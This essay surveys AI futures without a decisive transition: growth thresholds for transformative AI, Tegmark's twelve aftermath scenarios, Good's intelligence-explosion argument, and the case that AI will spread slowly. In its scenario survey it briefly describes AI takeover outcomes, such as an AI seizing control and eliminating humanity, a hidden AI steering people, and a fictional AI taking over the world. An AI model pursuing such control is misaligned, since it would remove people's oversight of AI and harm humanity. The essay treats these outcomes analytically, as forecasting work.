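# Worlds Without a Decisive AI Transition: Long Plateaus and Slow Diffusion

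## What counts as a world without a decisive AI transition

A world without a decisive AI transition is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) never causes a sharp break in human history. AI may be very good at many things, and nearly everyone may use it. But people still do much of the necessary work, incomes rise at about the twentieth-century rate or more slowly, and AI does not enable any government, company or machine to dominate everyone else. This could happen in several ways. The best systems could stop gaining important new abilities for a long time (a capability plateau). Firms, courts and hospitals could take many decades to absorb what the systems can already do (slow diffusion). Or a few essential tasks that machines do badly, which economists call weak links, could limit total output, however cheap everything else became.

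Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that people argue over whether advanced AI would help or harm humanity but tend to neglect the prior question of whether it would transform society at all. They divide participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and attribute the split more to beliefs about how technology changes over long periods than to technical knowledge. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement arises simply because people use the same words for events of very different sizes.

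### Effects and abilities

A decisive AI transition is a period, short by historical standards, in which AI changes the economy or the distribution of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on AI's effects, while two better-known terms describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a skilled human, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for AI safety researchers, makes the same distinction between effects and capabilities.

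Definitions of AGI differ a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects them in a report for RAND, an American research organisation. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers checked it. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. Several surveys ask about machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. A stricter definition requires machines to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A forecast of AGI therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies a definition.

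The effects-based approach comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a longer definition that any one of three developments would satisfy:

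- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, powerful enough to be the main driver of the transition.

He meant the term to cover systems that lack many human abilities.

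*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares earlier definitions, finds it far from clear how large a change "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" means. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser reported that most readers took the phrase to mean something much too small, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In his charts, the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death, the two world wars or the later "revolutions" of electricity and computing.

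Growth rates suggest a more modest change. According to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), the first Industrial Revolution raised English productivity growth from about 2 percent to 5 percent per decade. Yearly growth in world output per head then rose from 0.54 to 1.20 percent with the second revolution, and from 1.20 to 2.50 percent with the third. The study therefore models an AI revolution as multiplying growth by about 2.3, which would raise a rate of 2.5 percent a year to a little under 6 percent.

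*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) sets a much higher bar, explosive growth, which it defines as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used 20 to 30 percent as her test for transformative AI. With explosive growth, the world economy would double every two or three years instead of the current 20 to 30, according to Davidson's shorter companion article, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Electrification in Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

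Later writers changed the threshold. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires a year's output to exceed 130 percent of the highest level in any earlier year. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, requires the fast growth to last at least a decade. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets an intermediate threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it requires productivity to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. For comparison, the Economic Innovation Group (2026) discusses a recent rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, and AI's role in that rise is unsettled.

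The growth thresholds in use range from about 6 percent to 30 percent a year. Explosive growth is enough for a decisive transition, but it is not necessary, because other effects also matter.

Another effect is on the need for human labour. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed the economic models and found that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and lower the share of income that goes to workers. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise a model by Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share approaches zero even though humans keep some economic role. The remaining effect is on power. Agrawal and colleagues also describe work by Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig on whether AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, in which case control of the AI systems would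 become the main political question.

A test based on growth alone can miss a transition. A second RAND study compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where fully autonomous AI can replace human workers completely. Across many simulations with varied assumptions, Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, which the study presents as an upper bound on the economic gains. An economy that now grows at 2 percent a year would then grow at about 6 percent, far below explosive growth, but a society that no longer needs its workers has clearly gone through a decisive transition.

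### What the systems can do and how far people use them

People often confuse what the best AI systems can do with how widely they are used. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Next, organisations put it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, productivity, employment or the balance of power between states begins to shift measurably. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be correct. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap reflects the wording of the questions, so it is a poor estimate of how long diffusion takes, but it does show how much forecasts depend on which variable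 is being predicted.

Crossing the two variables gives four combinations.

| | Little or slow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **The best systems stop short of AGI** | Marginal AI: a few trades depend on it and most do not | Mature tools: AI is everywhere, and people still do what it cannot |
| **The best systems reach AGI or beyond** | Unused ability: cost, law, habit or distrust keeps strong systems out of most work | Decisive transition |

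Marginal AI, mature tools and unused ability all count as worlds without a decisive transition. Weak links mostly fall under mature tools, because the systems may be superhuman at many tasks and still fail at some that production requires. Unused ability is the extreme form of slow diffusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a milder form, in which AI is a "normal technology" that spreads over decades. The present world does not fit neatly into any of the four, since capabilities have lately risen much faster than measured output.

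The table is only a guide, and where it conflicts with AI's actual effects, the classification should follow the effects. Karnofsky's surveillance system would count as decisive if it let one government dominate the others, even if it were narrow, held only by that government and useless for office work. Conversely, widely used AGI might leave growth near its old rate if laboratory work, construction or official approval remained slow. Whether that world had avoided a transition would depend on how much it still needed human workers and on who controlled the machines.

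### Hard cases

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A world where it takes twenty-five years, with no single month in which everything changes, still has a decisive transition and so falls outside the subject. A slow takeoff gives people more time to respond, but the resulting change is just as large. A transition can also take decades and still be short by historical standards, as the first Industrial Revolution did from about 1760 to 1840.

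Growth of 4 percent a year for a century is harder to classify. Davidson includes a rise to that rate in the "standard story", his term for the forecasts he contrasts with explosive growth. But 4 percent is twice the rate at which income per head in the leading economies has grown for 150 years, and it would make people about 50 times richer by the end of the century. If humans remained necessary to production and power stayed dispersed, no short period in that century would count as a decisive transition. It would not be a non-transformative equilibrium either, because that term means a lasting state in which AI is in wide use, humans remain necessary to production, and growth stays within or below its historical range. The 4 percent world is best treated as a borderline case, and anyone who gives a probability for "no transition" should say whether they include it.

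Human-level AI could also exist and cost too much to use widely. Karnofsky provided for this by requiring roughly human cost. Erdil and Besiroglu make the point quantitative with a simple model in which technology stands still and the economy grows only by building more machines and more AI workers. Growth passes 30 percent a year if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7),

where c is the cost in dollars, for computing and electricity, of an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. With a saving rate of 20 percent the ceiling is about $15,000. That is also their rough estimate of what computing power equal to a human brain cost at the time. Raise the cost tenfold, to $150,000, and the condition holds only if the economy invests everything it produces.

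A world where AGI exists but costs too much to use widely therefore counts as one without a decisive transition, since the ability is there but mostly unused. This may not last long. If the cost halved every five years, it would fall tenfold in about seventeen years. Even before then, a state that could afford a few thousand such systems might use them to work on weapons, and so change the distribution of power well before the economy changed.

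A world that plateaus for thirty years and then goes through a decisive transition counts as a world without one only for those thirty years. People who plan pensions, schools or defence within that span would be right to treat it that way. A claim that there will be no transition therefore needs a date, because "none by 2060" is a far weaker claim than "none for three hundred years". AI research has already come out of "winters", periods when progress and funding fell away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has been sceptical that any plateau could last for centuries.

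### Prohibition and collapse

A world that deliberately forbids advanced AI may look much like a plateau from day to day, with limited systems, human workers and ordinary growth. But unlike a plateau, which needs nobody to maintain it, a ban has to hold everywhere for as long as the technology remains within reach. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally take lasting global coordination and perhaps control over many scattered developers, as training costs fall and the rewards for defecting stay high.

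Ordinary rules such as medical licensing, liability law and safety testing slow the use of every technology, and they count as part of slow diffusion rather than as prohibitions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. A workable test is to group a world with the prohibitions if a decisive transition would follow within a few years of governments lifting the rule.

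Collapse is easier to separate from the worlds considered here, which keep their institutions and technical base. After a nuclear war or a very severe pandemic, there might be no AI transition because no industry would be left to build the chips. The same distinction explains why Erdil and Besiroglu measure growth against the previous peak. If a disaster halved world output and recovery then added 30 percent in one year, output would still be only 65 percent of its old level, so that growth should not count as an AI boom.

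### Why duration matters

Growth compounds, so a rate that seems small over a decade produces a very large increase over centuries. An economy that grows at a yearly rate g for t years multiplies its income by (1 + g)^t. At 2 percent, the long-run rate for income per head in the leading economies, income is multiplied by about 7 after a hundred years and by about 380 after three hundred.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | After 100 years | After 300 years |
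|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 percent | 50 years | 4 times | 64 times |
| 2 percent | 35 years | 7 times | 380 times |
| 4 percent | 18 years | 51 times | about 129,000 times |

The slowest row matches a possibility that Davidson takes seriously for the whole world economy, that by 2100 it doubles only every fifty years or so. At that rate, output still grows 64-fold in three centuries. At 2 percent annual growth, the counterpart of someone earning $50,000 a year would earn about $360,000 a century later and about $19 million after three centuries, at constant prices. Price comparisons over such a span mean little, since most of what the later person bought would not exist today. But a world without a decisive AI transition would still become much richer if it kept up the growth that rich countries have managed for 150 years, which is a demanding assumption.

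The 4 percent row is also relevant to the borderline case above. An economy growing at that rate could pass for an unusually good version of the familiar one over a century, but not over three.

Explosive growth of 30 percent a year would multiply output about fourteenfold in a decade. At 2 percent a year, the same increase takes roughly 130 years, long enough for several generations to rewrite their laws, retrain for new work and reconsider what they want from AI.

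## Why lists of outcomes after superintelligence assume that it arrives

Several writers have listed the kinds of world that could follow the arrival of superintelligence. These lists, or aftermath typologies, usually leave out worlds in which AI becomes common and useful but causes no sharp break in history. Their focus on what follows superintelligence would explain the omission, except that the best-known list also includes worlds where superintelligence never arrives, and in none of these does AI simply fall short of expectations.

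### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

*Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), lists twelve futures for the next ten thousand years. Some include cyborgs (people with machine parts) and uploads (human minds running as software).

| Scenario | What the world is like | Is there a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploads and machines live side by side under property rights | Yes, many |
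| Benevolent dictator | One AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | Robots do nearly all the work, and a guaranteed income replaces private property | No |
| Gatekeeper | An AI blocks any rival superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can | Yes |
| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people, who still feel in control | Yes |
| Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use what it invents | Yes |
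| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humanity | Yes |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy heirs | Yes |
| Zookeeper | AI keeps some people alive, and they feel like zoo animals | Yes |
| 1984 | A worldwide surveillance state bans the research | No |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to early medieval farming | Not any more |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out first, through war or disease | No |

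Eight of Tegmark's twelve scenarios include a superintelligence and four do not. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a line or two for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Three of the summaries explain why superintelligence never comes: a surveillance state forbids it, people abandon modern technology, or humanity goes extinct. The summary of the egalitarian utopia gives no reason, but Tegmark's book explains that nobody there has an incentive to build superintelligence.

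Tegmark takes that scenario from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*. The basic income covers any reasonable need, so there is little point in trying to earn more. Tegmark doubts that the scenario would last. He notes that the novel never explains why people still do the inventing, and he suspects that its brain implants would eventually lead to superintelligence. Even without superintelligence, the scenario includes a decisive transition rather than a plateau, because robots do virtually all the work and the economy no longer needs human labour.

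The other three scenarios are even further from a world where AI disappoints. In the 1984 scenario, machine learning far below the human level is enough to search everyone's calls, purchases and movements for signs of revolt. Tegmark thinks that only a global totalitarian state could make people give up a powerful technology, because any country that kept it would in time overpower those that did not. In the reversion scenario, a superintelligence called Prometheus causes the return to simpler technology. An engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million, robots raze the cities, and Prometheus is then destroyed in a deliberate thermonuclear explosion. In the self-destruction scenario, nobody survives.

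Daily life looks most like a plateau under the gatekeeper, where helper robots are slightly less intelligent than people and technology has stopped advancing, but only because a superintelligence stopped it. Tegmark's list has no entry for a world where AI never reaches human level, or reaches it and then stops improving. He certainly knew of this possibility. In the previous chapter, his first big question is whether people will ever create human-level AGI, and he mentions experts who think it will not happen for hundreds of years, if at all. He also asks whether there would be a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

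A general encyclopedia article on AI aftermath scenarios, which draws heavily on his book, states its assumptions more openly. All its scenarios assume that economic growth continues until the economy could support everyone in great comfort without most people having to work. They also assume that advances in AI make humans unnecessary to the economy, because robots become cheaper to produce, easier to adapt and more capable. The growth assumption could partly come true without an AI transition, since ordinary growth would make people far richer over a few centuries, but the economy would still need human workers. The article briefly mentions doubters near the end, such as Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, who thought such machines were unlikely for a long time.

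### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic reason for expecting superintelligence comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has four steps:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
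2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any person.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same, and the improvements add up to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument assumes that someone builds the first ultraintelligent machine. He had separate reasons for thinking this likely, and they were guesses. Good (1962) suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more again. Engineers could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By 1965 he thought it more probable than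 not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The missed date does not refute the rest of his argument, but it shows that the argument has no bearing on whether or when someone will build the first machine.

A defender can reply that self-improvement only needs a machine that is very good at AI research, not one that beats everyone at law and poetry. That makes the first step more likely, but the argument then depends more on the second, because better AI requires chips, electricity, data and experiments as well as design. Tegmark separates improvements that need only new software, which could take seconds or hours, from those that need new hardware, which might take months or years. Good's definition also compares the machine with one person, although large organisations build AI systems. A machine that outdoes each of ten thousand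 researchers might not outdo all of them together. This gap may be easy to close, since anyone who could afford one such machine could perhaps run many copies.

Whether a human-level AI goes on to build a better one also depends on cost. Tegmark imagines an AI that costs $1 million for each hour of human-level work. Human programmers could improve it far more cheaply, so they would keep their jobs until its cost fell below their wages.

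Good was most confident about the last step, where he had the least reason to be. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the earlier steps don't establish how large each improvement would be. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10 percent better and each later one brings half the percentage gain of the one before. Even an endless series of redesigns would then make the machine only about 21 percent better than the original. Real returns may not shrink like that, and Tegmark thinks a rapid increase is likely if further progress does not become much harder, but how returns change is an empirical question. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restates Good's idea as a question about the growth that comes from reinvesting intelligence in producing more of it. Yudkowsky takes the explosion very seriously, but he titled one of the paper's final sections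 "An Open Problem".

Good's argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that a world could stay for long at the point where machines do AI research as well as people. It is much weaker against a world of mature tools, where the systems still fail at something the research needs.

Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, challenged this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge accepted the runaway and disagreed with Good only about what would follow.

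### Stakes and stories

Someone could accept these doubts and still leave plateaus off the list because they think plateaus matter less. If AI stalls, governments can handle it much as they handle other technologies, whereas a superintelligence might settle the future permanently. Time spent thinking about superintelligence might then do far more good than the same time spent on plateaus.

That can be a sound reason for choosing a research topic, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is more likely. Suppose superintelligence and a plateau each have a one-half chance, and an hour of work is worth ten times as much if superintelligence is coming. A researcher should probably work on superintelligence, but the chance of a plateau is still one half, and someone deciding how to fund pensions should use that figure.

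It is also doubtful that slower worlds have low stakes. Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that AI could come to dominate gradually, over many decades or even hundreds of years. Value lock-in (the permanent entrenchment of one set of values) could also happen during slow growth. In Tegmark's own 1984 scenario, for example, a surveillance state lasts for many millennia using AI well below the human level. Tegmark also thinks the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war is very unlikely to be as low as one in a thousand if people keep behaving as they do. Even at one in a thousand, a plateau lasting three hundred years would carry about a 26 percent chance of at least one such war.

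The argument is stronger when it rests on timing. If AI stalls, later generations will have time to study the problem and correct mistakes, but people have to prepare for a fast transition before it starts. So even someone who thinks a plateau is more likely has a reason to work on superintelligence now.

Storytelling may have shaped the lists as well. *Life 3.0* opens with a tale in which a team called the Omegas builds an AI called Prometheus and takes over the world, and several of the book's twelve scenarios continue it. Stories like this need a decisive event, and a century in which hospitals slowly reorganise their work has none. *60+ Possible Futures*, a long list from an online forum, also includes such events. Among its routes to a world without AGI are a fright that puts researchers off, a single "pivotal act" that makes AGI impossible to build, and human extinction. It is hard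 to know how much stories have influenced the lists. Sceptics also have a favourite story, the bubble that bursts, and a slow plateau would not fit that either.

### Conditional lists

Tegmark has a fair reply to some of this criticism. He says that his list is not exhaustive and that his chapter on takeoff assumes human-level AGI. He also wants readers to ask which future they would prefer, and thinks it is a mistake to ask passively what will happen. His list can serve that purpose without covering the case where superintelligence never arrives.

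This defence is incomplete because the list also includes the 1984 and self-destruction scenarios, neither of which requires human-level AI. When a list includes some worlds where superintelligence never arrives, readers can easily assume that it includes all the important ones.

Even a strictly conditional list misleads people who forget the condition. Take some invented numbers. An analyst thinks that if superintelligence arrives this century, there is a 50 percent chance that people control it and live well, a 30 percent chance that it governs them kindly, and a 20 percent chance that it kills everyone. These shares add up to 100 percent, so they look like a full forecast. To find the actual probability of each outcome, the analyst must multiply by the chance that superintelligence arrives at all:

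P(outcome) = P(outcome, given arrival) × P(arrival)

The table shows the result for two different chances of arrival.

| Outcome this century | Share on the conditional list | If arrival is 90 percent likely | If arrival is 60 percent likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People control the AI and live well | 50 percent | 45 percent | 30 percent |
| The AI governs people kindly | 30 percent | 27 percent | 18 percent |
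| The AI kills everyone | 20 percent | 18 percent | 12 percent |
| No superintelligence arrives | Not listed | 10 percent | 40 percent |

If superintelligence is 60 percent likely to arrive, the 40 percent chance that it does not is larger than the chance of any outcome on the list. A reader who took the list at face value would put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 20 percent instead of 12, and would overestimate the good outcomes in the same proportion. If arrival is 90 percent likely, the correct figure is 18 percent, so the error is small. Leaving out non-arrival therefore distorts the estimates much more for people who are unsure whether superintelligence is coming than for people who are nearly certain that it is.

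The bottom row contains prohibition, collapse and decisive transitions without superintelligence, such as the egalitarian utopia, as well as plateaus, so it does not give the probability of a plateau. The number of scenarios on a list does not measure probability either, since two-thirds of Tegmark's scenarios contain a superintelligence because he found that many worth describing.

### Is there a moment of arrival?

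The calculation treats arrival as an event that either has or has not happened by a certain date. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI is such an event. OpenAI had recently released o3, a model that could search the web and use software tools as part of its reasoning. Some commentators were already calling o3 a kind of AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

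Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb affected the war and world politics at once. They expect AGI to have neither property. In their view, no threshold of ability has special significance, and crossing one would have no immediate effect on the world.

They support this by going through the ways in which people define AGI:

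- **By its effects.** The definition in OpenAI's charter, for instance, turns on economically valuable work, and how much of that AI can do depends on the world as much as on the machine. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test of the system can settle.
- **By its inner workings.** Some researchers want to know whether a system really understands and plans. This is very hard to observe, and systems can pass behavioural tests such as the Turing test without having the inner qualities that the tests were meant to reveal.
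- **By its behaviour.** Most definitions come down to scores on benchmarks, and developers can raise those scores without making a system useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect, once its effects had spread. Some of their examples of what AI agents could not do quickly became outdated, but their argument about definitions does not rely on them. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard institute with which both are affiliated, summarised their view as being that meaningful effects will come from long-term diffusion rather than sudden breakthroughs.

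They apply the same reasoning to power. They argue that the first country to build AGI would not dominate the others, because hundreds of thousands of technologists know how to build AI models and the knowledge spreads quickly. They estimate that Chinese companies are at most six to twelve months behind American ones, which matters little if the benefits take decades to spread. They also distinguish a system's capability, the tasks it can solve, from its power, its ability to change its surroundings, and argue that people decide how much power a system gets, however capable it is.

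The case against a visible moment of arrival is convincing, but it does not rule out a decisive transition. The Industrial Revolution was decisive, though nobody can name the day it began. A decisive AI transition would also be defined by its effects, so people might recognise it only afterwards. The claim about power is weaker, because it requires everyone with a strong system to keep choosing restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives and regulation to encourage that, but their essay leaves out military AI, and governments may have the most reason to let machines act alone in war.

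They also make a concession relevant to Good's argument, accepting that AI already automates a significant part of AI research. They expect computing costs, the need for real-world data and experience, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas to keep limiting progress. But they allow that they could be wrong, and that unlimited self-improvement could cause some sudden effects even if wider diffusion stayed slow, so they want early warning systems for it. They think AGI would be a poor warning because a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from self-improvement, or be close to self-improvement without meeting the definition.

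### Schemes with room for a plateau

Some classifications do include worlds where AI changes little. Nick Bostrom sorted humanity's futures into four families, one of which is a plateau. In 2019 Seth Baum and co-authors also used four categories in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*:

- **Status quo trajectories**, in which civilisation stays in a state broadly similar to its present one into the distant future.
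- **Catastrophe trajectories**, in which one or more events do civilisation significant harm.
- **Technological transformation trajectories**, in which radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
- **Astronomical trajectories**, in which it expands beyond Earth into the wider cosmos.

A world where AI disappoints would belong with the status quo trajectories. Baum and co-authors think status quo trajectories are unlikely to last into the distant future, especially because of slow astronomical changes such as the warming of the Sun, which will boil away the oceans in about a billion years. Their view is compatible with a plateau of three centuries. The category is loose, since it is hard to say whether a society hundreds of times richer than today's would still be "broadly similar" to it.

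*Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 list by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, first separates worlds where AI progress fizzles out from worlds where it does not. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls fairly soon. AI still has a significant effect on the world, but it falls well short of what people had hoped, as nuclear power did. Politics could cause this, or the cost of data and computing could rise so steeply with performance that humans remained the better choice for most jobs.

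Aaronson and Barak's scheme includes a world that Tegmark's list lacks, AI-Fizzle. AI capabilities have risen a long way since they wrote in 2023, so a fizzle would now begin from a much higher level. Their scheme has no separate category for strong AI that spreads slowly. Even in "Futurama", the mildest world where AI does not fizzle, AI brings a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, which is already a decisive transition.

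Governments have a more recent scheme. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out four scenarios for AI capabilities up to 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses them too:

| Scenario | AI capabilities by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Largely unchanged from the middle of the 2020s |
| Progress slows | Still improving, but more gradually than in recent years |
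| Progress continues | Improving at about the recent rapid pace |
| Progress accelerates | As good as humans or better across most or all cognitive abilities |

Officials, and not only sceptics, therefore consider a stall possible. But their scenarios don't specify how much people use AI systems. The economy could still change a good deal after progress stalled, as firms adopted existing capabilities. The Centre for Future Generations arranges its five scenarios, the first of which is called "The Plateau", by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is.

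The main limitation of the OECD scheme is that it only looks ahead to 2030. A stall from late 2026 to 2030 would last only a little over three years, and a decisive transition could still follow in 2035. Baum and co-authors consider the distant future, when almost nothing resembling the present seems likely to survive. A plateau of between thirty years and a few centuries would be too long for the OECD's scenarios to cover and very short on the timescale that Baum and co-authors use.

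## The argument that AI will spread slowly

AI systems could keep improving quickly and still change the economy slowly, because people and organisations need time to put them to use. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They call slow change their median expectation and give no probabilities.

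This argument doesn't require AI capabilities to stall. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they wrote that a weak release should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone less so. The rapid progress since then therefore doesn't refute their view, though evidence about adoption could.

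### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an AI technique to its social effects into invention, innovation and diffusion. Diffusion has two parts, adoption by individuals and adaptation by organizations, which move at different speeds. One person can learn a new tool in weeks, while a hospital may need years to rearrange its work around it. Narayanan gave an example of each of these four stages in slides for a World Bank conference.

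| Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that extend what AI can do | Large language models | Lessons from real use arrive slowly |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | A code editor with AI built in | A system that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn new habits |
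| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | Many people have to agree and act together |

Invention also depends on the later stages, because developers learn what to fix from real use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay's premises, contrasts the chess program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero trained against itself for about three hours before it surpassed every human player in history, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades. A chess program can play endless practice games because the rules determine the winner immediately, but engineers discover which situations a car handles badly only by putting it on the road. If most valuable work resembles driving more than chess, developers have to wait for people to use each version before they can improve it.

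Computer code is an awkward case for this premise because a program can run code and check the result without any customer, so AI systems can practise in the laboratory. Some people who expect fast progress also think a superhuman AI coder would have general skills, such as planning, that carry over to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even good coding tests leave out much of what software engineers do.

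### What the speed limits are

Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can kill people. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Nobody can test a complex model under every condition in which it will be used, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in the most consequential uses, diffusion lags decades behind innovation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a shorter lag for medicine. Diagnostic systems that match humans in research often need another three to five years for regulators to approve them, clinics to integrate them and doctors to train on them.

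Developers also lack much of the information they would need. Companies keep valuable methods secret, privacy law restricts the use of personal records, and much of what an organisation's employees know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. A new accountant watches colleagues to learn which clients pay late and which rules the office ignores. An AI trained on documents would miss most of that. Other knowledge doesn't exist yet, and producing it requires experiments on people, for example to test drugs or economic policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not, and should not, let AI run such experiments very quickly.

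Reorganisation is less predictable than individual learning. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous costs of not modernising it. The obstacle is getting institutions to act together, which no engineer can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, and that rivals can cancel out each other's gains. If AI helps the lawyers on both sides of a case write more, the clients may simply pay for longer filings.

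These limits vary a great deal between occupations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while experts expect self-driving cars to remain limited in 2030. AI could therefore take decades to spread through the whole economy but still change some professions very quickly.

### Test scores and useful work

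Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, exaggerate how close the systems are to doing real jobs. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but this is weak evidence that it could practise law. The exam mainly tests recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and gives little weight to the skills a lawyer needs with an actual client. Narayanan and Kapoor see a general pattern in which the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

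This premise is harder to defend in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) can work for a long time on large projects. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues in a newsletter also named *AI as Normal Technology*, examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google released neither the prompt nor the code, and did not report checking whether the agents had copied existing programs. Still, the five researchers accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They now recommend judging agents on real projects, with proper records, because benchmarks cannot cover work of that length.

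Their point about measurement still holds, but it is weaker than it was in 2025. A finished piece of software that outsiders could inspect and run would be fairly strong evidence of usefulness, while a high exam score was weak evidence.

### How factories took up electricity

The main historical support for slow diffusion comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he compared computers with dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, to explain why productivity growth had been so disappointing while microelectronics advanced so fast.

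Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet nearly two decades later, in 1900, only 3 percent of homes used electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*.

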